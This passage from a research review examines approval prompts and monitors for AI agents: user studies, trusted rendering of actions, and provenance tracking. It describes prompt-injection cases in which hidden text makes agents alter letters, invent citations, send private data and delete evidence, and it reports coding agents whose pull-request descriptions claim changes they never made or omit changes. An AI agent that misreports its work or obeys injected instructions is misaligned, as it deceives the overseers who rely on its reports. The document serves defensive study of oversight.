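These designs highlight a fact, whereas Chrome's blue button highlights an answer. Looking carefully at "Miicr0s0ft" gives a person a new reason to refuse, but looking carefully at "Microsoft Corporation" does not. By contrast, when Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had earlier redesigned several warnings to follow general guidelines, people took the new versions more seriously but were no better at telling high risks from low ones.

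The method works only if someone knows in advance which field matters and that field is reliable. The researchers chose the publisher's name partly because an outside authority has to certify it, whereas a developer can give a program any name. If an agent could write the highlighted field itself, forcing people to read it would only make them pay closer attention to the agent's version of events.

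### Working with a compromised agent

The browser studies leave open whether people notice a problem when the agent helping them is the source of it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested this with 303 people, most of whom used AI often. Each did three of nine tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering emails. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task, for example by hiding instructions in a document that it read. They assigned each person one of three kinds of warning:

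- a static notice at the start of the session
- a reminder with a small icon beside every answer
- an alert that interrupted the user when the agent's output was suspicious, and that they had to acknowledge

After each task, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing a risk. By this generous measure, 8.6% noticed a risk with the static notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Only 24% had noticed the static notice itself.

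Far fewer participants could describe the attack correctly, only 2.7% with the static notice. The paper gives 17.2% for the alert, apparently on the same measure, though it labels the two figures inconsistently. Attacks were hard to identify because participants saw only the result. In one task, invisible text in a job advertisement made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. A participant might notice the odd spelling and reasonably take it for a slip, since nothing on the screen pointed to the hidden text. But an approver often doesn't need the full explanation. Somebody who sees that an email is about to go to a stranger can refuse to send it without knowing how the agent came to write it.

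Li and colleagues describe three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results tables give 183, 60 and 60. Another table lists 85 people who noticed an attack. That is 28% of the total, which is higher than any of the three rates, so those rates may be shares of tasks rather than people. The difference between the static notice and the alert is still large enough to take seriously, but the difference between the reminder and the alert is too small, since with 60 people in each group it would be 12 people against 15.

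The study also lacked tasks in which the agent behaved normally. An alert that calls something suspicious will make some people answer "Unsure" even when nothing is wrong, so part of the improvement may be a general increase in doubt. The researchers had also planted the attacks themselves, so they could show the alert in the right place, whereas a real detector would miss some attacks and interrupt harmless work. Finally, participants reported their suspicions in a questionnaire after finishing the task, so the 25.0% doesn't measure how many would have pressed Refuse.

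### The cost of checking

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | What the compromised agent did | Noticed, static notice | Noticed, alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Stopped searching and invented its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Inserted an odd spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel | Added $10 to one company's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Sent private details to an attacker, then deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

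Li and colleagues attribute this to the time and effort needed to check a suspicion. People who couldn't check easily tended to guess. A user can check a citation by opening it, and can find an odd spelling by rereading a letter. To discover the false fare, they would have to look up the price elsewhere, and in the email task the agent had removed the messages that would have revealed the problem.

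This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and the tasks differed in other ways. If 60 people saw the alert, only about 20 did each of these tasks, so 15% is three people and 50% is ten.

Simple arithmetic also suggests that the length of a check matters. Suppose that 5% of the deletions an agent proposes are harmful and that a check always reveals the problem. On average, checking is worthwhile if a harmful deletion would set the user back by more than 20 times as long as the check takes. A one-minute look in the folder is therefore worthwhile if a harmful deletion would set the user back more than 20 minutes. Opening all 4,212 files on the shared drive for five seconds each would take nearly six hours. That is worthwhile only if the setback would exceed about 117 hours, so a user who skips such a check isn't necessarily careless.

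### When a warning makes people feel safer

Participants who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the attack often trusted AI more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert made them more aware of possible threats, which "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as evidence that the system was protecting them, and perhaps assumed that anything it didn't flag had passed a check. People made a similar mistake about the browser padlock, and an agent's explanations can similarly raise confidence.

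Among people who saw the alert, those who still missed the attack rated the session as more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 out of 5 against 3.96). Li and colleagues argue that users regard the interruption as a valuable safeguard. That may be so, but enjoying a safeguard, like feeling informed or in control, is poor evidence that it works.

Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants were sure that they could spot problems with AI, but those with high confidence noticed attacks about as often as the others (8.0% and 8.9%). IT professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than everyone else. The paper calls this the "Expert's Paradox", but the differences come to only a few people in each group, so it is safer to conclude that technical experience didn't clearly help.

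### Naming the fact to check

Li and colleagues conclude that telling people to "be careful" is ineffective when they think of the agent as a partner. General advice also leaves them to work out what to be careful about. A prompt for the shared drive could add any of these warnings:

| Warning | What the user still has to do | With no contracts in the folder |
|---|---|---|
| "Be careful. Deleting files can be risky." | Think of what might be wrong, then find out whether it is | The same warning |
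| "Check that this folder contains no contracts." | Open the folder and search it | The same warning |
| "This folder contains 37 contracts, including `lease_2024.pdf`. You asked to keep contracts." | Open the lease, if in doubt | No warning |

The general warning would probably make people refuse a little more often in both versions of the folder, as the redesigned certificate warnings seem to have done at both the bank and the library. It might also reassure some people that the system checks for dangerous deletions.

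Telling the user to check for contracts is better, because it reminds them of something the bare command omits. A user who spends a minute searching the folder will then refuse in the harmful case and approve in the harmless one. But a busy user will skip the search and learn nothing about this particular folder from the prompt.

The warning about 37 contracts reduces the check to reading one line and perhaps opening one file. It should help even people who don't check anything, since it appears only when there is a conflict. No one has compared these three warnings on an agent's prompt. The closest evidence is the experiment with the misspelt publisher, in which people only had to notice the decisive fact on the screen.

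A designer could also use those attention-forcing methods, for instance by keeping Allow inactive until the user has moved the mouse across "37 contracts". The choice of field would matter a great deal. Some software makes people type the name of whatever they are about to delete, which prevents a stray click. But typing `/shared/archive` shows only that the user read the path, which is the same whether or not the contracts are still there.

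## When the agent describes its own action

A line about 37 contracts helps only if it is true, so it matters where the text comes from. Agent narration is the agent's own description of the action it wants to take. Trusted rendering is text that separate software generates from the exact action that will run, without using the agent's words. For the shared drive, narration might read "Removing old files from the archive. Contracts are kept." A trusted rendering of the same command would read "Delete /shared/archive and everything in it".

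The narration is false, but it may be an honest mistake. In the example, the agent sorted the files by name without opening any of them, so it could easily have concluded that the contracts are elsewhere. The approver would see the same sentence if the agent had described its plan instead of what the command does, or if somebody had taken control of the agent through instructions hidden in a file.

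### Seeing what you sign

Digital signatures had this problem before AI agents did. A signature proves that somebody's key was used to sign certain data, but the person holding the key knows only what the screen showed them. If the screen shows one contract and the device signs another, the signature is valid and the person has agreed to something they never read. Engineers call the requirement that the two match "what you see is what you sign". It fails when a party that benefits from a mismatch controls the display, and an agent usually controls the chat or terminal where its own approval prompts appear.

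Payment law contains the same idea. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) notes that remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud and therefore requires what it calls dynamic linking. Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets out four conditions:

- The payer knows the amount and the payee.
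- The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code that the payment provider accepts matches the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Providers must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. So if someone approves a payment of €80 to a plumber, nobody can use that approval to send €800 or to pay someone else. An ordinary one-time code doesn't prevent this, because it confirms the payer's approval without being tied to a specific amount or payee. For batches of payments, the rule ties the code to the total amount and the list of payees.

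A payer mostly needs to know the amount and the payee, but no two facts are enough for every kind of action an agent can take. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill simulated an approver who sometimes overlooks details. When the prompt showed only a payee and an amount, 20% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 6% when it showed everything in the request. The approver's error rates are assumptions, but it makes sense that more harmful requests succeed when the prompt leaves out details. For example, a prompt that shows only an email's recipient would not reveal that the wrong file is attached.

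### A card computed from the action

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill also built a reference design that applies both parts of the payment rule to agents. It relies on a gateway, a program on a separate machine through which the agent has to pass to send mail, change files or spend money. An action that needs approval goes through seven steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway a call, which names a tool and the arguments for it. It can attach an explanation.
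2. The gateway rewrites the call as a standard description. This records the tool, the kind of effect (such as delete, send or pay), the arguments, everything the action targets, and who asked for it and when. The explanation isn't part of it.
3. The gateway computes a digest of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character does.
4. It stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number.
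5. The user opens a page on their phone and sees a card that the gateway has computed from the stored description.
6. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that contains the digest.
7. The gateway runs the stored description, once. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, the digests don't match and nothing runs.

In symbols, with SHA-256 as the standard function for making such fingerprints:

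- digest = SHA-256(standard description)
- signed message = SHA-256(digest, approval number, single-use random number, any standing permission)

The second step is harder than it looks because the same thing can be written in many ways. For example, `../archive` and `/shared/archive` may be the same folder, so the gateway converts every path to its full form before computing the digest. It also rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list.

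The approval card's title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path that the action touches. Names that the agent chose for its arguments go in a separate part of the card, so that nobody can mistake them for the card's own labels. The card flags any command that contains a small program. It keeps the agent's explanation, but in a collapsed box labeled as untrusted.

Few of these protections are standard. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks for building agents. They were able to test whether eight approval mechanisms ran the action that had been approved, and in four of them another program could change the action after approval. Frameworks that pass on the exact arguments leave the developer to decide how to show them.

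The researchers used a program for checking security protocols to prove that, in their design, no action runs without a matching approval. The proof holds only if three assumptions are true. The first is that the approver decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation, which no proof can establish because it is a claim about human attention. The second is that the page displays the card accurately, since a phone signs a digest without displaying it. The third is that only the phone's owner can register it.

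A trusted card also contains only what the software can work out from the call. The command for the shared drive has a single target, so the card would show the path `/shared/archive` without any mention of contracts. That is better than the false statement "Contracts are kept", but it omits as much as the bare command does. To count the contracts, the software would have to look inside the folder and compare its contents with the user's request.

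### Fifteen models as approvers

To find out how much the source of the text matters, Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models from nine companies act as approvers. Each model judged three versions of 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests, answering each version four times, for a total of 6,120 decisions across all models. The last row of the table averages the paper's per-model figures.

| What the model saw besides the user's request | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
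|---|---|---|
| Agent narration only | 30% | 0% |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation in a labelled box | 98% | 16% |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 98% | about 19% |

With the card, every model caught at least 90% of the harmful requests, compared with 13% to 52% with narration.

The 30% depends partly on the mix of requests the researchers chose. They sorted the harmful ones into eight groups. In three groups the narration contained no sign of the problem, so the models caught none of the harmful requests in those groups. Some harmful requests had exactly the same narration as harmless ones. The comparison is therefore a test of omission. It shows that these models recognise a harmful action when they are shown the decisive fact, and that an agent's narration can leave that fact out.

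Most of the false refusals came from dummy text, such as "report placeholder", that the researchers had put in the emails and uploads. This text appeared on the card but not in the narration. In 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, the model objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of a real report, a sensible objection that a person might well have raised. Without those cases, the false refusal rate would be about 2%. The dummy text can't explain the catch rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss. In real use, though, a card that shows more will always give an approver more to object to.

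No people took part in the study, and the paper makes no claim about how often people would catch the same requests. Models are a poor substitute for people here because they process every word of a card, whereas many people skim. The result applies more directly to products in which a model approves the actions. There are many of these now, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on several plans would use a model reviewer from 14 August 2026. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* is the closest experiment with people, because only some of its volunteers could see the action's exact arguments.

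### How often agents misdescribe their work

If agents nearly always described their actions accurately, trusted rendering would be a precaution against rare attacks. Pull requests give some idea of how often agents' descriptions are inaccurate. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, with a description that the project's maintainers read before accepting or rejecting the changes, much like a large approval prompt.

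*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents on how well their descriptions matched the code changes. A description lost points if, for example, it mentioned tests but the agent had changed no test files. The scoring flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%) as clear mismatches. In a sample that people checked by hand, it found only 55% of the real mismatches, and 26% of those it flagged were false alarms, so 1.7% is a rough figure and may be too low.

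Two researchers classified 432 full or partial mismatches. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed a change that the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. An approver who believes a false claim will be disappointed later, but an omission is more dangerous because the approver allows something they don't know about.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the 406 mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. The low rate for mismatched requests is weak evidence that maintainers noticed most of the problems, because 234 of those requests came from GitHub Copilot. Maintainers accepted only 3.4% of the 234, perhaps because many were empty or unfinished. Based on the published counts, they accepted about 62% of the mismatched requests from the other four agents and 82% of those agents' other requests.

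*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring. It found that agents' descriptions generally fit the changes, with similarity scores slightly above those for requests written by people. However, these scores compare the overall meaning of two texts, so a description could score well and still omit a deletion that the approver needed to know about.

### Explanations and overreliance

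Accurate explanations can mislead people too. They can increase overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines mainly as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. Researchers had hoped for years that explanations would reduce overreliance by letting people look for flaws in the reasoning. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, although people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

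One reason may be that people don't judge each explanation on its merits. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Explanations can still help if they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that people relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made checking much quicker than solving the problem themselves. Fok and Weld (2024) argue that an explanation's usefulness depends mainly on how much easier it makes checking. The results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) fit their view. Adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no clear sign that people had become better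 at telling good advice from bad.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had no way of checking. They gave 125 people with a high-school education problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. The participants had to say whether each answer was right and earned a small bonus when they judged correctly. Each group of 25 saw something different beside the answer:

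| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% |
| Arguments for the answer | 42% | 26% |
| The model's full reasoning | 46% | 25% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 49% | 34% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improved people's judgment. The table supports this less firmly than they suggest. People who saw the full reasoning rejected as many wrong answers as people who saw nothing, and far fewer right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. People who read the summary also did better than those who saw nothing, rejecting more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the full range across groups, from 42% to 53%, is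 a difference of about 11 judgments.

Even so, of the additions, only the arguments in favour were associated with fewer rejections of wrong answers, and an agent's explanation in an approval prompt is usually an argument in favour. Participants also called these arguments helpful most often, 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful.

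### Reviewing what an agent did

People who supervise an agent can usually check at least some of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants mostly reviewed finished work, while an approver decides before an action runs. In both situations, people have to find the agent's mistakes in its own account.

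In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary interface, which lists the agent's steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza with two extras read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart, and believed it, although the cart contained two. Trusted rendering would have avoided this mistake by taking the number from the cart.

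In the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. Participants saw a finished task and decided whether the answer was right.

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Right answers identified |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The list also took the longest to review, averaging almost nine minutes compared with six and a half for the others. The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible plan can contain a badly executed step, and the flowchart showed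 the plan clearly but made its execution hard to see.

The third study compared the ordinary interface with a new one built around the list of requirements and assumptions, with each item linked to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, two of them wrong. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Accuracy hardly differed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a gap of two judgments out of 48.

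The published averages also show that those two judgments came from people rejecting two fewer right answers with the new interface, which slightly lowered the false refusal rate. People identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the catch rate stayed at 54%. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. These numbers are tiny, and the data are compatible with no gain in speed. The rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from chance.

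The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the report was false, because the researchers followed the agent's account when they prepared the interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. A tick looks like the result of a check, but these were based only on the agent's claims. An approval prompt with "✓ Contracts kept" would have the same fault unless software had checked the folder.

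### Longer accounts make some models stricter

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a long, confident account made five language models more alert as reviewers. The models reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations, which either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. They could always see customer reviews that exposed the error. Only the assistant's account of its work varied, from none to a step-by-step report in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked the broken requirement.

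The models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. However, the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% without an account to 60% with a detailed one, while they caught perhaps four more errors out of 285. In signal detection terms, their criterion shifted but their sensitivity stayed about the same, meaning they rejected recommendations more readily but were about as good at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

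The five models differed a lot. With the most elaborate account, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected 96% of the correct recommendations, up from 58%, whereas the rejection rates of two of Anthropic's Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The Qwen model was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so filtering by confidence would not have caught its mistakes.

Naming the restaurant in each customer review removed part of the problem. In one version of the test the reviews didn't name it, and about 60% of the wrongful rejections in that version included the complaint that the restaurant couldn't be identified. With the most elaborate account, adding the names cut the Qwen model's false refusal rate from 96% to 65%. This is a reason for an approval card to attach every fact to the thing it describes, as in "37 contracts in /shared/archive". Even with the names,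 three of the five models rejected more correct work as the account grew longer. Some seemed to treat any claim they couldn't confirm as false.

The experiments differ too much to show that explanations make people less critical and models more critical. The people judging exam answers had nothing to check the explanations against, while the models had all the evidence they needed to check them. Chen and colleagues included no human reviewers, and they point out that the result might not hold if the error were hidden.

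### Keeping or removing the agent's reasons

Even with a trusted card, a designer has to decide whether to show the agent's reasons beside it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model that reviews Claude Code's actions sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the agent's text to keep the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved something.

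Anthropic also tested showing the reviewer the agent's text and the tool results, and the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The test added both at once, so their separate effects are unknown. When the reviewer saw only the calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The version Anthropic released let through 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

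Anthropic acknowledges that leaving out the agent's text has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

The 15-model comparison gives less reason to remove the explanation. When the trusted card was shown, removing the agent's text changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. False refusals were, if anything, slightly more common without the text. Perhaps a short note in a labelled box does less harm than a long transcript of the agent's commentary. The evidence for model approvers is therefore mixed, and developers can decide whether to include the explanation by testing the model they intend to use.

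No study has directly tested whether people believe an agent's description of its own action. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes the agent's text whenever it is on the screen. When the agent described a harmful action as the one the user wanted, 54% of the harmful actions succeeded even with the trusted card, and removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. Because the simulation assumes that the approver believes the agent, it shows only how many harmful actions could succeed if people did the same. Some probably would, since explanations have often made people more trusting, and in some phone studies people granted more permissions when the app gave a reason, whatever the reason was.

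The best argument for keeping the agent's text is that some of its information is available nowhere else. Software can compute what a command will delete, but not why the agent chose those files. If the agent wrote "I treated every file older than two years as old, and I opened none of them", most users would think of the contracts at once. Participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues praised the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. Several also got confused when a summary gave them results without the steps behind them.

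The content of the agent's text may matter more than whether the text appears. A stated assumption gives the user something to check, unlike an assurance such as "This is safe". It is also more credible, because an agent that only wanted approval would have no motive to volunteer a weakness. A harness could ask the agent for its assumptions and the best argument against the action, similar to the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, and discard everything else. The agent might still leave out the assumption that matters, so this can only supplement the card.

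It is harder to decide whether to show the agent's text by default. Keeping it in a closed box protects users who would be swayed by it, but if they open the box as rarely as people open "more options" on a cookie banner, most will never see the agent's assumptions. An open box shows users the assumptions, but also the text that could sway them. A reasonable compromise would be to show one or two assumptions under the card, with a label such as "Written by the agent, not checked", and keep the rest in a closed box. No one has tested whether people pay attention to such a label.

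Showing both texts also helps the user catch a false note, if the card includes a count of the files. Suppose the card reads "Deletes 37 contracts" and the agent's note reads "Contracts are kept". A user who sees both learns that the agent is wrong about its own action, which is a reason to refuse this deletion and to look again at whatever else the agent has done. If the harness removes the note, the user can still refuse, but won't learn that the agent described the action wrongly.

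## Showing the effect of an action against the request and the earlier steps

An exact description of one action may not give a reviewer enough information to decide whether to approve it. For example, an agent may email a file with the correct name to the correct address and still breach the user's instructions because of something it did several steps earlier.

### An attachment made from raw invoice rows

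Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user gives an agent some supplier invoices to reconcile and allows it to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent then takes four steps:

1. It opens the invoices, as the task requires.
2. It reads a note from a supplier, in which an attacker has planted instructions.
3. It follows those instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
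4. It requests approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name looks normal. Trusted rendering would show every detail of the call correctly, and a careful reader would still have no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if people can recognise it from the proposed call and its arguments alone, for example when the agent addresses an email to somebody the user ruled out. A violation is cumulative if people can recognise it only by relating the call to earlier steps, or to the material the agent used to make a file.

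Both can happen on the shared drive. If the agent proposed `rm -r /shared/contracts`, the path alone would reveal the violation. Suppose instead that the agent tidies up by moving the 37 contracts from that folder into the archive, and an hour later proposes to delete the archive. The move destroys nothing and the deletion looks like the clean-up the user ordered, but together they destroy the contracts.

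Whether the approver needs to see the earlier steps depends partly on what else the prompt includes. Anyone who opened `report.csv` would see a long list of invoices instead of a few totals, so a preview of the attachment might reveal the problem without them. A preview would be less useful if the agent had compressed the file or put the rows on page 40 of a report.

Some cumulative violations can be detected by adding up amounts. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe an agent that buys office supplies and needs approval for any purchase above $100. In one day it makes three purchases of $90, each within its authority, for a total of $270, which exceeds the company's daily limit of $250. A prompt for the third purchase would have to show the day's total to reveal the violation, because $90 is an unremarkable amount.

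In another of their examples, software checks an insurance customer's past losses of $210,000 against a limit of $250,000. A later document adds a claim for $75,000, but nothing repeats the check. An approval can go out of date in the same way. If the user approves sending a file and the agent then adds a page, the auditor will receive a different file from the one the user approved.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran an open model 60 times on a calendar task that limited how much it could disclose in total. The model exceeded the limit in 22 runs, although each disclosure was permissible by itself. Checking every action against the purpose of the task barely helped, leaving 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every failure and blocked none of the harmless runs. A second model never exceeded the limit, so the risk varies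 a lot between models.

Even the complete history of one run can fail to show that an action leaks information. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant may tell others when the user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. It offers one free slot when the busy hour is an ordinary meeting and a different one when that hour is a confidential job interview. Neither message reveals the reason by itself, but comparing the two runs would show that the offer depends on it. No approval prompt about a single message can show this. A safer design would keep the reasons from the program that writes the message.

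### The same requests in four interfaces

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer decided on six harmful and six harmless requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps. Volunteers also answered questions testing whether they understood the requests.

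| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Exact arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

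The catch rate rose from 45% in the top row to about 76% in the bottom row, while the approval rate for harmless requests fell by about six percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Volunteers approved 66 of 120 harmful requests with the short description and 39 with the full log. Exact arguments accounted for about half of that drop. The log and the user's restriction accounted for the rest, but the researchers added both at once, so it is unclear whether volunteers needed the history or only a reminder of what the user had forbidden. For local violations, the reminder might well be enough.

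Harmful approvals fell from 39 to 29 with the facts organised. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so organising the facts may have made no difference. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical, the chance that it helped is about nine in ten. That would justify a larger experiment, but not much confidence in the size of the effect.

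The other comparisons between the log and the organised version are also uncertain. Comprehension was about five points higher with the organised version, but that interval includes zero too. Harmless approvals were 1.7 points lower after adjustment, with an interval from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of 7.5. The organised version was probably quicker, since the interval for the time saved runs from 0.1 to 11 seconds. But volunteers rated their workload with it at 43 out of 100, almost the same as with the log (44) and far above the short description (27).

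Organising the facts made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the organised version. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file that passed through several other files first, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

That is plausible, but these requests weren't especially difficult for either group. Seven of 30 is 23%, about the same as the organised version's overall rate and lower than the log's. Oddly, people with the log did better on long chains than on other requests, but with only 30 decisions in each group this may be chance. Volunteers also approved 7 of 40 local violations with the organised version and 10 of 40 with the log, so some people evidently approve harmful requests even when the call itself shows the violation.

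### Four design principles

The organised version follows four principles. Its designers call it the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

The prompt repeats the user's restriction at the top, in the user's own words, so the approver doesn't have to remember it. The restriction also helps the software behind the prompt detect violations. When Hossain and colleagues had their monitoring program check actions against a general rule about sensitive actions instead of the user's restriction, it found 30 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

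Each approval should be tied to the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted record, and the software checks again if any of them changes after the review.

A **statement of the combined effect**, placed directly above the buttons, connects the proposed action to the relevant history. In the invoice case, it begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that sending the attachment would transfer it to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, because a verdict would have given the organised version a fact that the log lacked and spoiled the comparison. A commercial product doesn't have this constraint and could point out the conflict.

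Every claim should be checkable. The interface highlights the events that support the statement, lets the approver open them, and shows a gap where evidence is missing.

The experiment tested these principles together, so it can't show which of them matter. Highlighting may have helped as much as the statement, since it picked out two relevant events from a dozen, which is much of what the approver would otherwise have to do.

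The statement "built from raw invoice rows" would also be true of a harmless file of totals, because the agent has to add up the rows to produce them. An approver who took the statement as a warning would refuse a file that the user wanted. The monitor is meant to check how the agent derived a file as well as where the data came from, and the prompt should show the result. "Contains 380 invoice rows" and "Contains four totals and no invoice rows" would distinguish the two cases.

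For the version of the shared drive in which the agent has moved the contracts, a prompt that follows all four principles might contain these lines:

- You asked: "Delete the old files but keep the contracts."
- Action: delete `/shared/archive` and everything in it.
- Effect: permanently deletes 37 files that the agent moved here from `/shared/contracts` at step 2.
- Not checked: 112 scanned documents with no readable text.

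The third line would be different if a colleague had since moved the contracts back. The software could produce the line by recording the move, and would not need to recognise a contract by its contents.

### Missing evidence

To write such a line, the monitor has to keep track of where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues use a cautious rule. When an agent reads several files and then writes a new one, the new file inherits the origins of everything the agent read:

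- origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ origins(input 2) ∪ … ∪ origins(input *k*)

The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left includes at least everything on the right. The rule may list an origin that contributed nothing, but it won't silently lose one that did. The monitor then gives one of three verdicts:

- unknown, if its record of the relevant files and steps is incomplete
- violation, if the record is complete and the effect would breach the user's restriction
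- allowed, if the record is complete and the effect would not breach it

The order matters because the monitor must check that it has enough evidence before calling an action safe. With only two verdicts, it would have to label a file from an unrecorded source as either allowed or forbidden. The first label would make a gap in the record look like a clean result, while the second would produce many false alarms and teach people that the warnings mean little.

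With a complete record, the monitor raised alerts in 107 of 120 harmful test cases, returned "unknown" in six and missed the violation in seven. In 120 harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. When the researchers withheld part of the record, it detected 64% of cumulative violations, down from 86%. Real tools often log their actions poorly, so the lower figure may be closer to what users would get.

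The tests also blocked every action with a verdict of "violation" or "unknown", without involving a person. With two small language models as agents, this cut harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, each out of 120 runs, and stopped four harmless tasks for each model. With the incomplete record, though, agents finished only 77% of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing. They haven't tested this, but it seems a sensible use of the approver's time, provided the approver can find the missing fact.

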